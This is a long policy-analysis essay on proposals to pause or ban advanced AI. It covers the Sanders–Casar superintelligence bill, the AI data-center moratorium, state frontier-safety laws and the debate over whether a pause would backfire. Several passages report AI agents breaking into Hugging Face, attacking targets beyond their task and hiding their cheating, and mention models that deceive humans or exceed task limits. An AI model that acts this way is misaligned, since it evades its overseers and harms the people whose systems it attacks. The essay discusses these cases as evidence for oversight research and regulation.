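People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those that already exist for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide, the penalty would apply to certain company decision-makers and to unaffiliated individuals who violate the law recklessly. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it.

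Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets. The sponsors also threaten them with a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Dissolving Google or Meta would close large businesses that have little to do with frontier AI. Even Stop AI would close only the relevant division of such a company. Prosecutors might hesitate to seek such a drastic penalty, which would make it a weaker deterrent for the largest companies.

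### Three descriptions of superintelligence

The sponsors described what they wanted to ban in three ways within three weeks:

- In the summary of September 3, Sanders and Casar covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.
- In a press release of the same day, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence".
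- In the release of September 23, which the Orlando Advocate reposted, they defined it as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains".

Stan reports that the bill covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, so it appears to use the narrower wording. The September 3 summary would have permanently banned AGI, as Stop AI wants, because a system that merely matches people across most tasks is AGI in the usual sense. The summary's "a broad range" is also a lower threshold than "most". A system that equalled people at 30 out of 100 tasks might meet the summary's definition, but it would have to beat them at more than 50 to meet the bill's.

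Neither wording specifies which people to compare the system with. The leading models of 2026 write code, translate and solve mathematical problems better than the average adult, but far fewer people would claim that they beat the best specialists in most fields. The choice of comparison group could therefore affect more models than the change from "match" to "exceed". Legislators could settle it by naming a group, such as qualified professionals, and a list of tasks. But the list would need regular updates, and a developer might deliberately leave its model weak at a few of the tasks. The law would also have to define a single system, because a thousand copies of a model working together may achieve much more than one copy.

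The bill also bans any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how well it performs on ordinary tasks. Nobody could safely test for that ability, and the similar definition in MIRI's draft treaty has the same problem.

President Trump has made the word "superintelligence" more confusing. In September he directed his administration to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A court would apply the law's definition, but a voter could now reasonably think that the sponsors want to ban all AI.

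### What would be illegal in autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill. Axios reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The table applies the main tests to Astra.

| Test | Would Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks (September 3) | Probably, and almost certainly if Brockman is right |
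| Exceeds people across most domains (September 23) | Possibly, if compared with the average adult; probably not, if compared with the best experts |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity | Nobody has shown that it could |
| Has a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" | Probably |
| Took 10^25 or more operations to train | Almost certainly |

Under the September 3 definition, OpenAI would probably have to withdraw Astra permanently. Under the later definition, OpenAI could argue that Astra is legal, but it would have to stop developing a successor until the department was ready. Tom's Guide says the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

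The precursor characteristics may cause more trouble than either definition. According to Roll Call, they include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar highlighted a ban on systems that show them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' release supports this objection, since they wrote in it that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI.

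Deception is an especially broad category. The agents in July's Hugging Face incident tried to hide their cheating, which is the kind of behaviour the sponsors fear, but a program that bluffs at poker also deceives humans. Unless the clause sets a minimum size or degree of danger, it could cover small, harmless systems.

The clause's effect depends largely on what happens when a model shows such a trait. Stan describes a model's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign, and the sponsors want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. If a company may repair a model and keep it, the clause resembles a product recall, but if merely having the trait is illegal, Astra and its main competitors would probably be illegal under any definition of superintelligence Congress chose.

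### Supporters and opponents

Some employees of the leading labs support the bill, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, names two. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. He called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", whereas the bill's ban is permanent.

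Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI welcomed the announcement as a sign of growing momentum. The Alliance for Secure AI, another group worried about the technology, did not endorse the bill. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but "a more measured approach" was necessary. Earlier in September he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi.

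Trump rejects a ban entirely, and told the United Nations the day before the bill was introduced that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Amodei, Altman and Musk have asked for more government oversight, which falls well short of a ban.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, criticized the bill most directly. On September 3, before the sponsors had published the full text, ITIF (2026) called it "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that the bill would deprive Americans of medical, scientific and economic benefits and give China a strategic advantage, while "many of the most dire risks remain speculative".

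### Testing the objections

Castro's warning about lost innovation applies fully only while the pause lasts. Casar replied to such concerns by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Work on specialised systems could continue. Training AlphaFold 2, for example, took about one three-thousandth of the bill's compute threshold. But many of the productivity gains Castro has in mind come from large general-purpose models, which the pause would freeze at their present level. The loss would be modest if the department were ready within a year, but could become very large if the Senate refused to confirm its leaders.

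Castro also wants safety research to proceed alongside development. The sponsors answer that the companies are already losing control of their systems, and Sanders said he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel". The July incident is good evidence that a company can lose control of its agents for days, but not that AI could overthrow a government. It therefore supports the bill's licences and inspections better than its permanent ban.

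The complaint that the crime is too vague is harder to answer. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. Nuclear weapons are a poor comparison because an engineer knows whether he is building one, while an AI developer cannot be sure what a model will be able to do before training it. The recklessness standard would protect someone who had no reason to expect the result. The charter system would help more, because a company could show the department its plan and get an answer before it started. This is close to the licensing regime that Max Tegmark defended against Dean Ball. Congress could make the crime clearer by punishing unlicensed training above 10^25 operations, a number a company can calculate in advance, and leaving judgements about superintelligence to the department.

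Castro's last objection is that China will not stop just because the United States does. The bill would make international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls part of American policy, and the AI department would work with the State Department towards a worldwide ban. Sanders compares this to Ronald Reagan's negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. But their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles required both countries to destroy their weapons under mutual inspection, and neither had to disarm first. The comparison therefore supports a joint ban better than an American ban that starts before any agreement with China. Roll Call reports that Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Neither the sponsors' summary nor their release mentions a way to lift the pause if China refuses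 to join.

But Castro goes too far when he says the bill would do "nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company, and American companies have the strongest models. Stopping those companies would remove the most immediate source of danger, at least until someone else caught up.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

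| | Ban in the bill | Pause in the bill | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop? | Superintelligence | Development of models above 10^25 operations | Nothing |
| Who must comply? | Every person and company in the United States | The same | Six companies, by choice |
| What starts it? | The bill becoming law | The bill becoming law | The signing on September 29 |
| What ends it? | Nothing | A fully staffed department with clear rules | No halt to end |
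| How would anyone check? | Federal monitoring and inspection | Federal monitoring and inspection | Outside auditors |

The accord continued the administration's existing approach. In June, Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary process for companies to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Casar had already criticised voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk, saying this "is not how this works in any other industry".

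The sponsors have some evidence for their position. Their first release said that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. This was unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in August. But Anthropic had withdrawn its unconditional promise in February, and any signatory could abandon the accord just as easily. The accord does have the advantage of already existing, so its auditors could begin work while the bill is pending in Congress, and they might collect evidence that a future regulator would need.

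### The bill after the November elections

Sanders wanted the ban to be an election issue. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said in Wu (2026), *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. Common Dreams reported that he and Casar argued the ban should be a top priority for Democrats if they won back the House and the Senate in the November 3 midterm elections. The Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

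The bill was still in committee in early November, according to Tom's Guide. If Congress does not pass it before the newly elected members take office in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Even with majority support in both chambers, they would normally need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Unless he changes his mind or many Republicans break with him, the bill is unlikely to become law before his term ends in January 2029.

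## Smaller demands on the way to a pause

No halt is likely to become law soon, so groups that want one also support smaller measures. Some would slow AI development or make it more expensive. Others would protect the power of American states to regulate AI, or make its development easier to monitor. In Britain, campaigners ask the government only to negotiate a treaty and take smaller measures. PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* says PauseAI UK does not want Britain to halt alone, although PauseAI's main proposal says individual countries should pause now.

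### The Data Center Moratorium Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026, six months before Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence. The sponsors called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", but it would stop only data center construction (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

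Under the text published by the U.S. Senate, nobody could start or continue building an AI data centre, or upgrade an existing one, once the bill became law. Half-built sites would stand idle, while finished ones could keep running. A site counts as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests:

- Someone uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined.
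- It can draw more than 20 megawatts (MW), enough for about 15,000 H100s, and has either liquid cooling or racks that take at least 20 kilowatts each.

The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either. Its definition of a data centre includes equipment and server racks, so replacing old chips with new ones might count as upgrading. If so, American computing power would stop growing and slowly shrink as chips failed; otherwise, owners could fill the same buildings with faster chips.

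The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine. The Secretary would publish quarterly reports on each data centre's water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies. The reports would not have to include how many chips a site has or whether it trains models, the facts a regulator would most need during a pause.

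### What would end the moratorium

Construction could resume once Congress had passed one or more laws that expressly ended the moratorium and ensured that:

- the federal government approves AI products as safe and effective before release;
- workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them;
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies;
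- communities can reject a data centre, and those that go ahead create union jobs.

Most of these conditions concern money, jobs and local control, and approval before release would not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Building could therefore resume even if no one has shown that developers can control their systems.

Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*, calls the moratorium an open-ended ban, because Congress would have to agree on everything from labour policy to the meaning of safe AI. He is right that this could take years, but a later majority in Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

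Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill quotes both open letters organised by the Future of Life Institute in its opening findings, as evidence that experts want "reasonable pauses". But the bill proposes a different policy from either letter. It would still allow the training runs that the 2023 signatories wanted to stop, and it includes neither of the 2025 statement's conditions for lifting its proposed prohibition.

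The emphasis on extinction weakened further when Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors. Sanders's release had listed "the future of humanity" among the things that AI products might threaten. Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) replaces that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability".

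### The ban on chip exports

The bill would also require the Secretary of Commerce to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, guarantee union jobs at data centres, shared AI profits and a local veto over each site, so the clause would at first block exports to nearly every country. This would reverse current policy. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

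Because most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, the ban would work only if the Commerce Department applied it to chips that never pass through the United States, as it already does with some of its controls.

### Whether it would slow frontier training

Existing data centres could support much larger training runs than those of 2025. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A million chips as fast as an H100, running at 40% of top speed, would finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month. Lacalle says, without giving a source, that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States.

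Most chips are used for other work, but a company could divert them to its largest training run. Suppose that run uses a tenth of the company's chips and triples in size every year. The company could keep this up for about 25 months (12 × log 10 ÷ log 3) without new chips, while better algorithms continued to improve its models. It would lose sales, so it might slow down earlier. Universities and small firms would probably feel the shortage first, because they would have to outbid the leading labs for computing power.

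In a hostile column, *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, Heffernan (2026) predicts that labs would spread training over many smaller clusters and move the heaviest work abroad. Companies already link distant sites. Microsoft, for example, trains single models across data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta. But linking sites only makes better use of existing chips. To expand abroad, a company would need more chips, and the export ban would make American ones hard to get. Chinese companies could still buy Huawei's, and Lacalle says China can finish a 100 MW data centre in less than a year, compared with about two years in the United States. The moratorium would therefore slow American companies gradually and Chinese companies much less.

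State moratoria are easier to avoid, because a developer can build in the next state. New York imposed the first one by executive order, and in October a broader version from its legislature was awaiting the governor's signature (Yildirim, 2026, *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium*). Nine states with an actual or promised pause hold 41% of planned American data center capacity, according to a count by the research firm Cleanview that Heffernan cites. Goldman Sachs expects these halts to be short.

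### Electricity bills and other reasons

Most supporters of a data centre moratorium have goals other than preventing superintelligence. More than 500 organisations have joined the environmental group Food & Water Watch's call for a national moratorium, and Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* mainly cites electricity prices, water and pollution. The Republican senator Josh Hawley also wants a moratorium. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) notes that he cosponsored the GRID Act, which would make data centres bring their own power supply so that households don't pay for it.

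This coalition could split easily. If every new data centre came with its own clean power plant and recycled its water, many supporters would have what they wanted, and frontier training would continue. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* (2026) that none of the sponsors' worries, "pursued in good faith", leads to halting construction. She has a point about electricity prices, which the GRID Act addresses more narrowly. Her argument is weaker for the risk of losing control of AI, because developers need computing power to build stronger models.

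In the November 3 elections, voters approved nearly every local proposal to halt or restrict data centres, including at least 14 in Ohio and eight in Maine, according to Business Standard's *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble*. The AI researcher David Krueger thinks these voters wanted more than lower bills. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), he says Americans favour a pause on AI development itself. That is doubtful, since more people in Quinnipiac's September poll chose slowing development than pausing it.

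The bill's prospects have improved since March, when most lawmakers of both parties rejected the idea (Daly, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). On November 17, leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). But Democrats will have only 56 seats in the new Senate, so the bill faces the same obstacles as the ban on superintelligence, both there and at the White House.

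### Copyright and liability

In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI listed a ban on training models with copyrighted material as one of two measures that would "effectively slow down" AI. It says the ban would also help artists and limit inequality. The British peer Lord Holmes has a private member's bill that touches on copyrighted works, though he wants general rules for AI rather than a pause (Holmes, 2026).

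A strict ban on training with copyrighted text would disrupt pre-training, since most modern books and articles are under copyright, but rich companies could buy licences. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, and it went on building larger models. A ban would also do little to stop companies from improving existing models with reinforcement learning on programming or mathematics. It would mainly raise costs, which smaller developers would find hardest to pay.

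PauseAI's other measure would hold developers liable for crimes people commit with their systems, to give developers more reason to make the systems safe. PauseAI UK also supports stronger liability. In the US Senate, Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act in 2025, which would let people sue under federal law over defective AI systems.

Liability works well for harm a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. It would therefore take too little care, and after an extinction nobody could sue. PauseAI's liability proposal is also very broad. Read literally, it would make a developer liable for every fraud committed with an email its chatbot helped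 draft, and the developer of an openly released model could not withdraw the model to prevent further claims.

### Audits and whistleblowers

Reporting rules have advanced further in American law than the other smaller measures. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one for companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison, finds that the three laws are very similar. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.

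| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; main duties in January 2028 |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous reporting channel |
| Local AI rules | Forbidden | Not addressed | Forbidden |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. Its auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a company with a weak plan could still pass. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company above the $500 million revenue threshold, each fine is at most 0.6% of annual revenue.

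It is unclear whether any pause group formally endorsed these three laws. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. The trade group NetChoice opposed it, objecting in its *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* that the standards and certifying bodies for such audits "simply do not exist". A pause would need them too, because somebody would have to confirm that companies had stopped. If NetChoice is right, campaigners have a reason to want the audits to start early.

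The same is true of protection for whistleblowers, which PauseAI wants as a way to detect forbidden training runs. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed an AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group concerned with catastrophic risks, has endorsed it (Center for AI Policy's *Bill endorsements*).

### Tracking chips

PauseAI also wants governments to track the location of AI chips. The US bill closest to this demand is the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers want to add parts of it to the annual defence bill. The push followed a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia later said it will make some overseas cloud companies verify the location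 of its chips.

The bill's supporters mostly want to keep advanced chips away from China. A pause treaty would need China to take part in the tracking, and China is unlikely to trust a system that the United States built to restrict it. The technology could still help, because an international inspector would otherwise need years to develop and install something similar.

### Keeping room for state laws

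In the United States, federal law can override state law, a power called pre-emption. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI rules. The online appeal *Americans, call your senators* gave readers a phone script for opposing the ban, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump then tried other ways to block state rules, including an executive order that December that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

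The main opponents of pre-emption are not pause groups. One is the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Others are the whistleblower organisations that signed the letter in Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). On November 22 the National Governors Association asked Congress to preserve the states' authority over consumers, workers and children, but to leave national and international risks to the federal government (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

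PauseAI wants California in particular to halt training, which the ten-year ban would probably have made illegal. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, is narrower. It would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, now proposes to let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Even the original wording might allow a state to halt training, though courts would have to decide.

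States can override cities in the same way. California's SB 53 forbids local rules on frontier AI, so it may already prevent San Francisco from enforcing the pause that Michaël Trazzi of Stop the AI Race requested in September.

### Whether small steps help

The Center for AI Policy considers "every step forward" valuable, even though it thinks Congress is far from protecting Americans fully. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Joseph Miller, the group's director, supports measures such as liability because he thinks they improve safety directly and can also increase the group's influence and credibility.

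Miller's main example is an August 2025 open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety tests (*60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*). Several signatories later spoke in a parliamentary debate that PauseAI UK had proposed, and one, Iqbal Mohamed, tabled the group's suggested amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Google gave the British government's AI Security Institute early access to its next major model, though Miller doesn't show that the letter was the reason. These are real gains for a group with about 20 regular behind-the-scenes volunteers, but none visibly brought a pause closer.

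Miller also warns that campaigners have strong short-term incentives to "water down" their demands, and that doing so would draw attention away from the worst risks. He is glad that the name PauseAI commits the group to a strong position.

Krueger objects instead that a moratorium on new data centres "isn't enough" because it does not cover chips. He and 26 other researchers propose a "hardwired" pause, in which factories stop making chips that can train AI and make chips that only run approved models. He says governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips. That is optimistic, since Koopmanschap and Barten expect public sources to miss about 5%. Governments can, however, search company records that researchers cannot.

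Small measures like the Illinois law could make continued development look safe, though neither Miller nor Krueger claims this. A company might write a modest safety plan, pass its audit and present the result as proof that nobody needs to stop it. Lawmakers might then feel they had dealt with the problem. But a published audit could also reveal failures that would otherwise stay secret, as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in did.

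Small measures also take up time that campaigners could spend on a pause. PauseAI US counts 194 meetings with lawmakers so far, and discussing copyright in such a meeting leaves less time to discuss a pause. But a lawmaker who would refuse to discuss a pause may agree to talk about whistleblowers. How much the lost time matters depends on how soon a campaigner expects superintelligence. A campaigner who thinks it is ten years away has time to wait for Illinois to train its auditors, but one who expects it in 2027 will see little use in audits that begin in 2028.

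## Whether a pause would backfire

Some people who fear advanced AI still oppose a pause because they think adopting one would make a catastrophe more likely. Many of their arguments date from a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, according to Scott Alexander's summary, *Pause For Thought* (2023). But the organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had requested in a letter that March, even though many participants had signed it.

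In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose made the main case against a pause. She argued that a halt would lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ended, deprive safety researchers of models to study and give careless developers the lead. She doubted that countries would ever agree on a worldwide pause, and thought the power needed to enforce one would itself be dangerous. She therefore ended the essay by assessing the pause she considered realistic, which would bind only some countries and would not restrict hardware.

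Opinions in this circle have changed. The EA Forum's list of posts, *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, includes Aaron Scher's "It's not obvious that getting dangerous AI later is better". Two years later he was the first author of MIRI's draft treaty.

### The jump after a two-year cap

Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fivefold a year. If governments cap training for two years but don't restrict chips, the first run after the cap can be 5 × 5 = 25 times larger than the last one before it. Without a cap, companies would reach the same size at about the same date, but in several steps. Belrose prefers the steps because each new model is only a little stronger than the last, so researchers can use well-tested models to help check the new one.

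The result is very different if governments also limit chips. The last column of the table adds algorithms that improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use.

| Chips during the two-year cap | Size of the first run afterwards | Counting better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power keeps growing fivefold a year | 25 times larger | 225 times |
| Factories hold output at its level on the first day | About 4 times larger | About 38 times |
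| Factories only replace broken chips | The same | 9 times |

A smaller jump remains in the middle row because every year's chips add to the total. Even a complete freeze on hardware leaves a ninefold jump unless governments also restrict research.

The figure of 25 may be too high even for a cap on training alone. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, and that part would not accumulate during a halt. Without it, fivefold annual growth becomes about 2.9-fold, and the jump after two years is about 8.5-fold. A jump that large would also require companies to keep buying chips during the halt. Belrose cites a doubling of computing power per dollar every 2.5 years, which amounts to a 16-fold increase in ten years but only 1.7-fold in two. Training compute has grown faster than that because companies have raised their budgets, as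 the same Epoch AI paper explains.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 essay, argues that a pause would shrink those budgets, and that chipmakers would invest less and fewer people would enter the field. One commenter disagreed, calculating that a three-year pause would allow a training run 32,000 times larger, with a factor of 64 from hardware, 64 from algorithms and 8 from spending. The hardware figure assumes that Nvidia releases three new generations of gaming cards in three years, each four times faster than the last, but Nvidia has taken about two years per generation. With Belrose's rate for hardware, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and the commenter's figure for spending, the run would be about 500 times larger, which is still an enormous jump.

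The commenter's claim that demand for chips would hold up was better supported. A cap on training would not stop companies from serving customers with existing models, and most chips are already used for that.

### A later arrival or a steeper climb

A larger first training run after a pause does not necessarily mean that dangerous AI would arrive sooner or more suddenly. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of what happens when a company restarts development. In one, the company immediately catches up to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it resumes its old pace from where it stopped, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years. The table applies both models to cases where a dangerous level of capability is one or three years of ordinary progress away.

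| Distance to dangerous AI | No pause | Two-year pause, full catch-up | Two-year pause, no catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of progress | Year 1 | Year 2, in a single leap | Year 3, gradually |
| Three years of progress | Year 3 | Year 3, after a leap and then a gradual last year | Year 5, gradually |

If companies fully catch up after a pause to where they would have been without it, the pause gains time only if dangerous models would otherwise have arrived before it ended. In that case, though, companies would jump straight from today's models to dangerous ones. If dangerous models were further away, the pause would gain no time and companies would skip the gradual early steps, but progress just before the danger would be as slow as it would have been without a pause. If companies don't catch up, the pause delays the danger.

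The answer is somewhere between the two models, and AI Impacts does not claim to know where. A company learns from each training run how to do a larger one, so without two years of practice it could not use 25 times more compute as well. A pause would also interrupt the revenue from stronger models that pays for the next ones.

Past technologies offer little evidence that progress fully catches up after a pause. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology while its main input kept improving (*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, 2023). The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War halted progress on the record in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. The record rose little until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke it. Two years of very rapid gains followed,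 but the record did not quite return to its earlier trend.

AI Impacts suggests that governments rarely lift a ban completely, and that investors and skilled workers move elsewhere in the meantime. But a commenter on the post objected that many technologies are held back by a lack of research on them, whereas AI may be held back by a lack of compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This objection is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the historical cases.

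Overhang would do more harm than the pause does good only if catch-up were fast and nearly complete and governments lifted the cap suddenly. They could instead raise it in stages. Suppose available compute grows fivefold a year and, after a two-year halt, governments let the cap rise tenfold a year. The 25-fold gap then halves each year and takes about 4.6 years to close (log 25 ÷ log 2). Belrose points out that legal training runs would still grow faster than they would have without the pause, in this example tenfold a year instead of fivefold. But companies would no longer make the whole jump in one run. She also doubts that politicians would stick to a careful schedule, because they would be under pressure from progress in other countries to end the halt quickly.

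A halt on construction would slow the catch-up after a pause, even if no schedule limited its pace. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, large clusters typically take one to two years to build and very large data centres one to three, though xAI finished its Colossus cluster in 122 days.

PauseAI calls overhang "a serious concern" in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*. It argues that nobody should resume development until they know how to build safe AI, whatever hardware exists by then. It also supports a pause on "relevant compute improvements", though in its proposal limits on hardware are only something governments "should consider". PauseAI's main argument works if the halt lasts until that safety condition is met. If a later government repealed the halt after ten years, the jump in AI capabilities would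 be much larger than after two.

### What safety researchers could study during a halt

Belrose thinks that safety research depends on feedback from real systems, with researchers observing how a model misbehaves, trying a correction and seeing whether it works. She calls the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 the last "pause", because researchers then had nothing like a general AI to experiment on. She thinks the theories they produced instead were mostly useless and that some misled the field. Others in the debate replied that the early theorists got some things right, including the general direction of later research.

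Her argument was stronger in 2023. A pause then would have left researchers with GPT-4, which she thought they could already align "pretty well". Researchers in 2026 have models that work for hours as agents, write most of some companies' code and sometimes ignore the limits of their task. They have plenty to study without training anything stronger:

- They can search a model's internal numbers for signs that it recognises a test or intends to deceive.
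- They can train a model to have a hidden flaw, then find out which methods detect it.
- They can test whether a weak supervisor can control a stronger model. In 2023, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2, and it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks.
- They can read the records of failures such as the Hugging Face break-in, which outside investigators have examined only briefly.

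Belrose's own optimism supports this kind of work. She calls AI models "white boxes" because researchers can read and change every number inside them, which nobody can do with a brain. She argues that training would therefore almost surely make a secret plan to harm people less likely, since such a plan doesn't improve a model's scores. Commenters answered that training also rewards planning and gathering knowledge, which a very capable model might use to cause harm. The Hugging Face break-in is a reason for caution because some agents attacked a target they had recognised as outside their task. Still, if access to a model's internals is as valuable as Belrose thinks, researchers could use it on the models they already have.

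During a pause, researchers could not find out whether a safety method still works on a system much more capable than any that exists. For this reason, PauseAI would let the agency it proposes approve some larger training runs, provided somebody can first assure that they are safe. If nobody can, PauseAI suggests that people could try to increase their own intelligence with other technologies, which would presumably take a very long time.

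The size of the loss depends on whether companies catch up afterwards. Let r be the value of a year of research on today's models, relative to a year of research on gradually improving ones. Without catch-up, a two-year pause adds 2r years' worth of research without displacing any, so it helps even if r is small. With full catch-up and danger three years away, researchers spend two of those years on today's models instead of improving ones, and they lose if r is below 1. If danger is only one year away, they get two years with today's models instead of one year with improving ones, and they lose only if r is below one half. Belrose's objection about research therefore relies heavily on her objection about overhang, unless a pause damages the field so much that r is negative.

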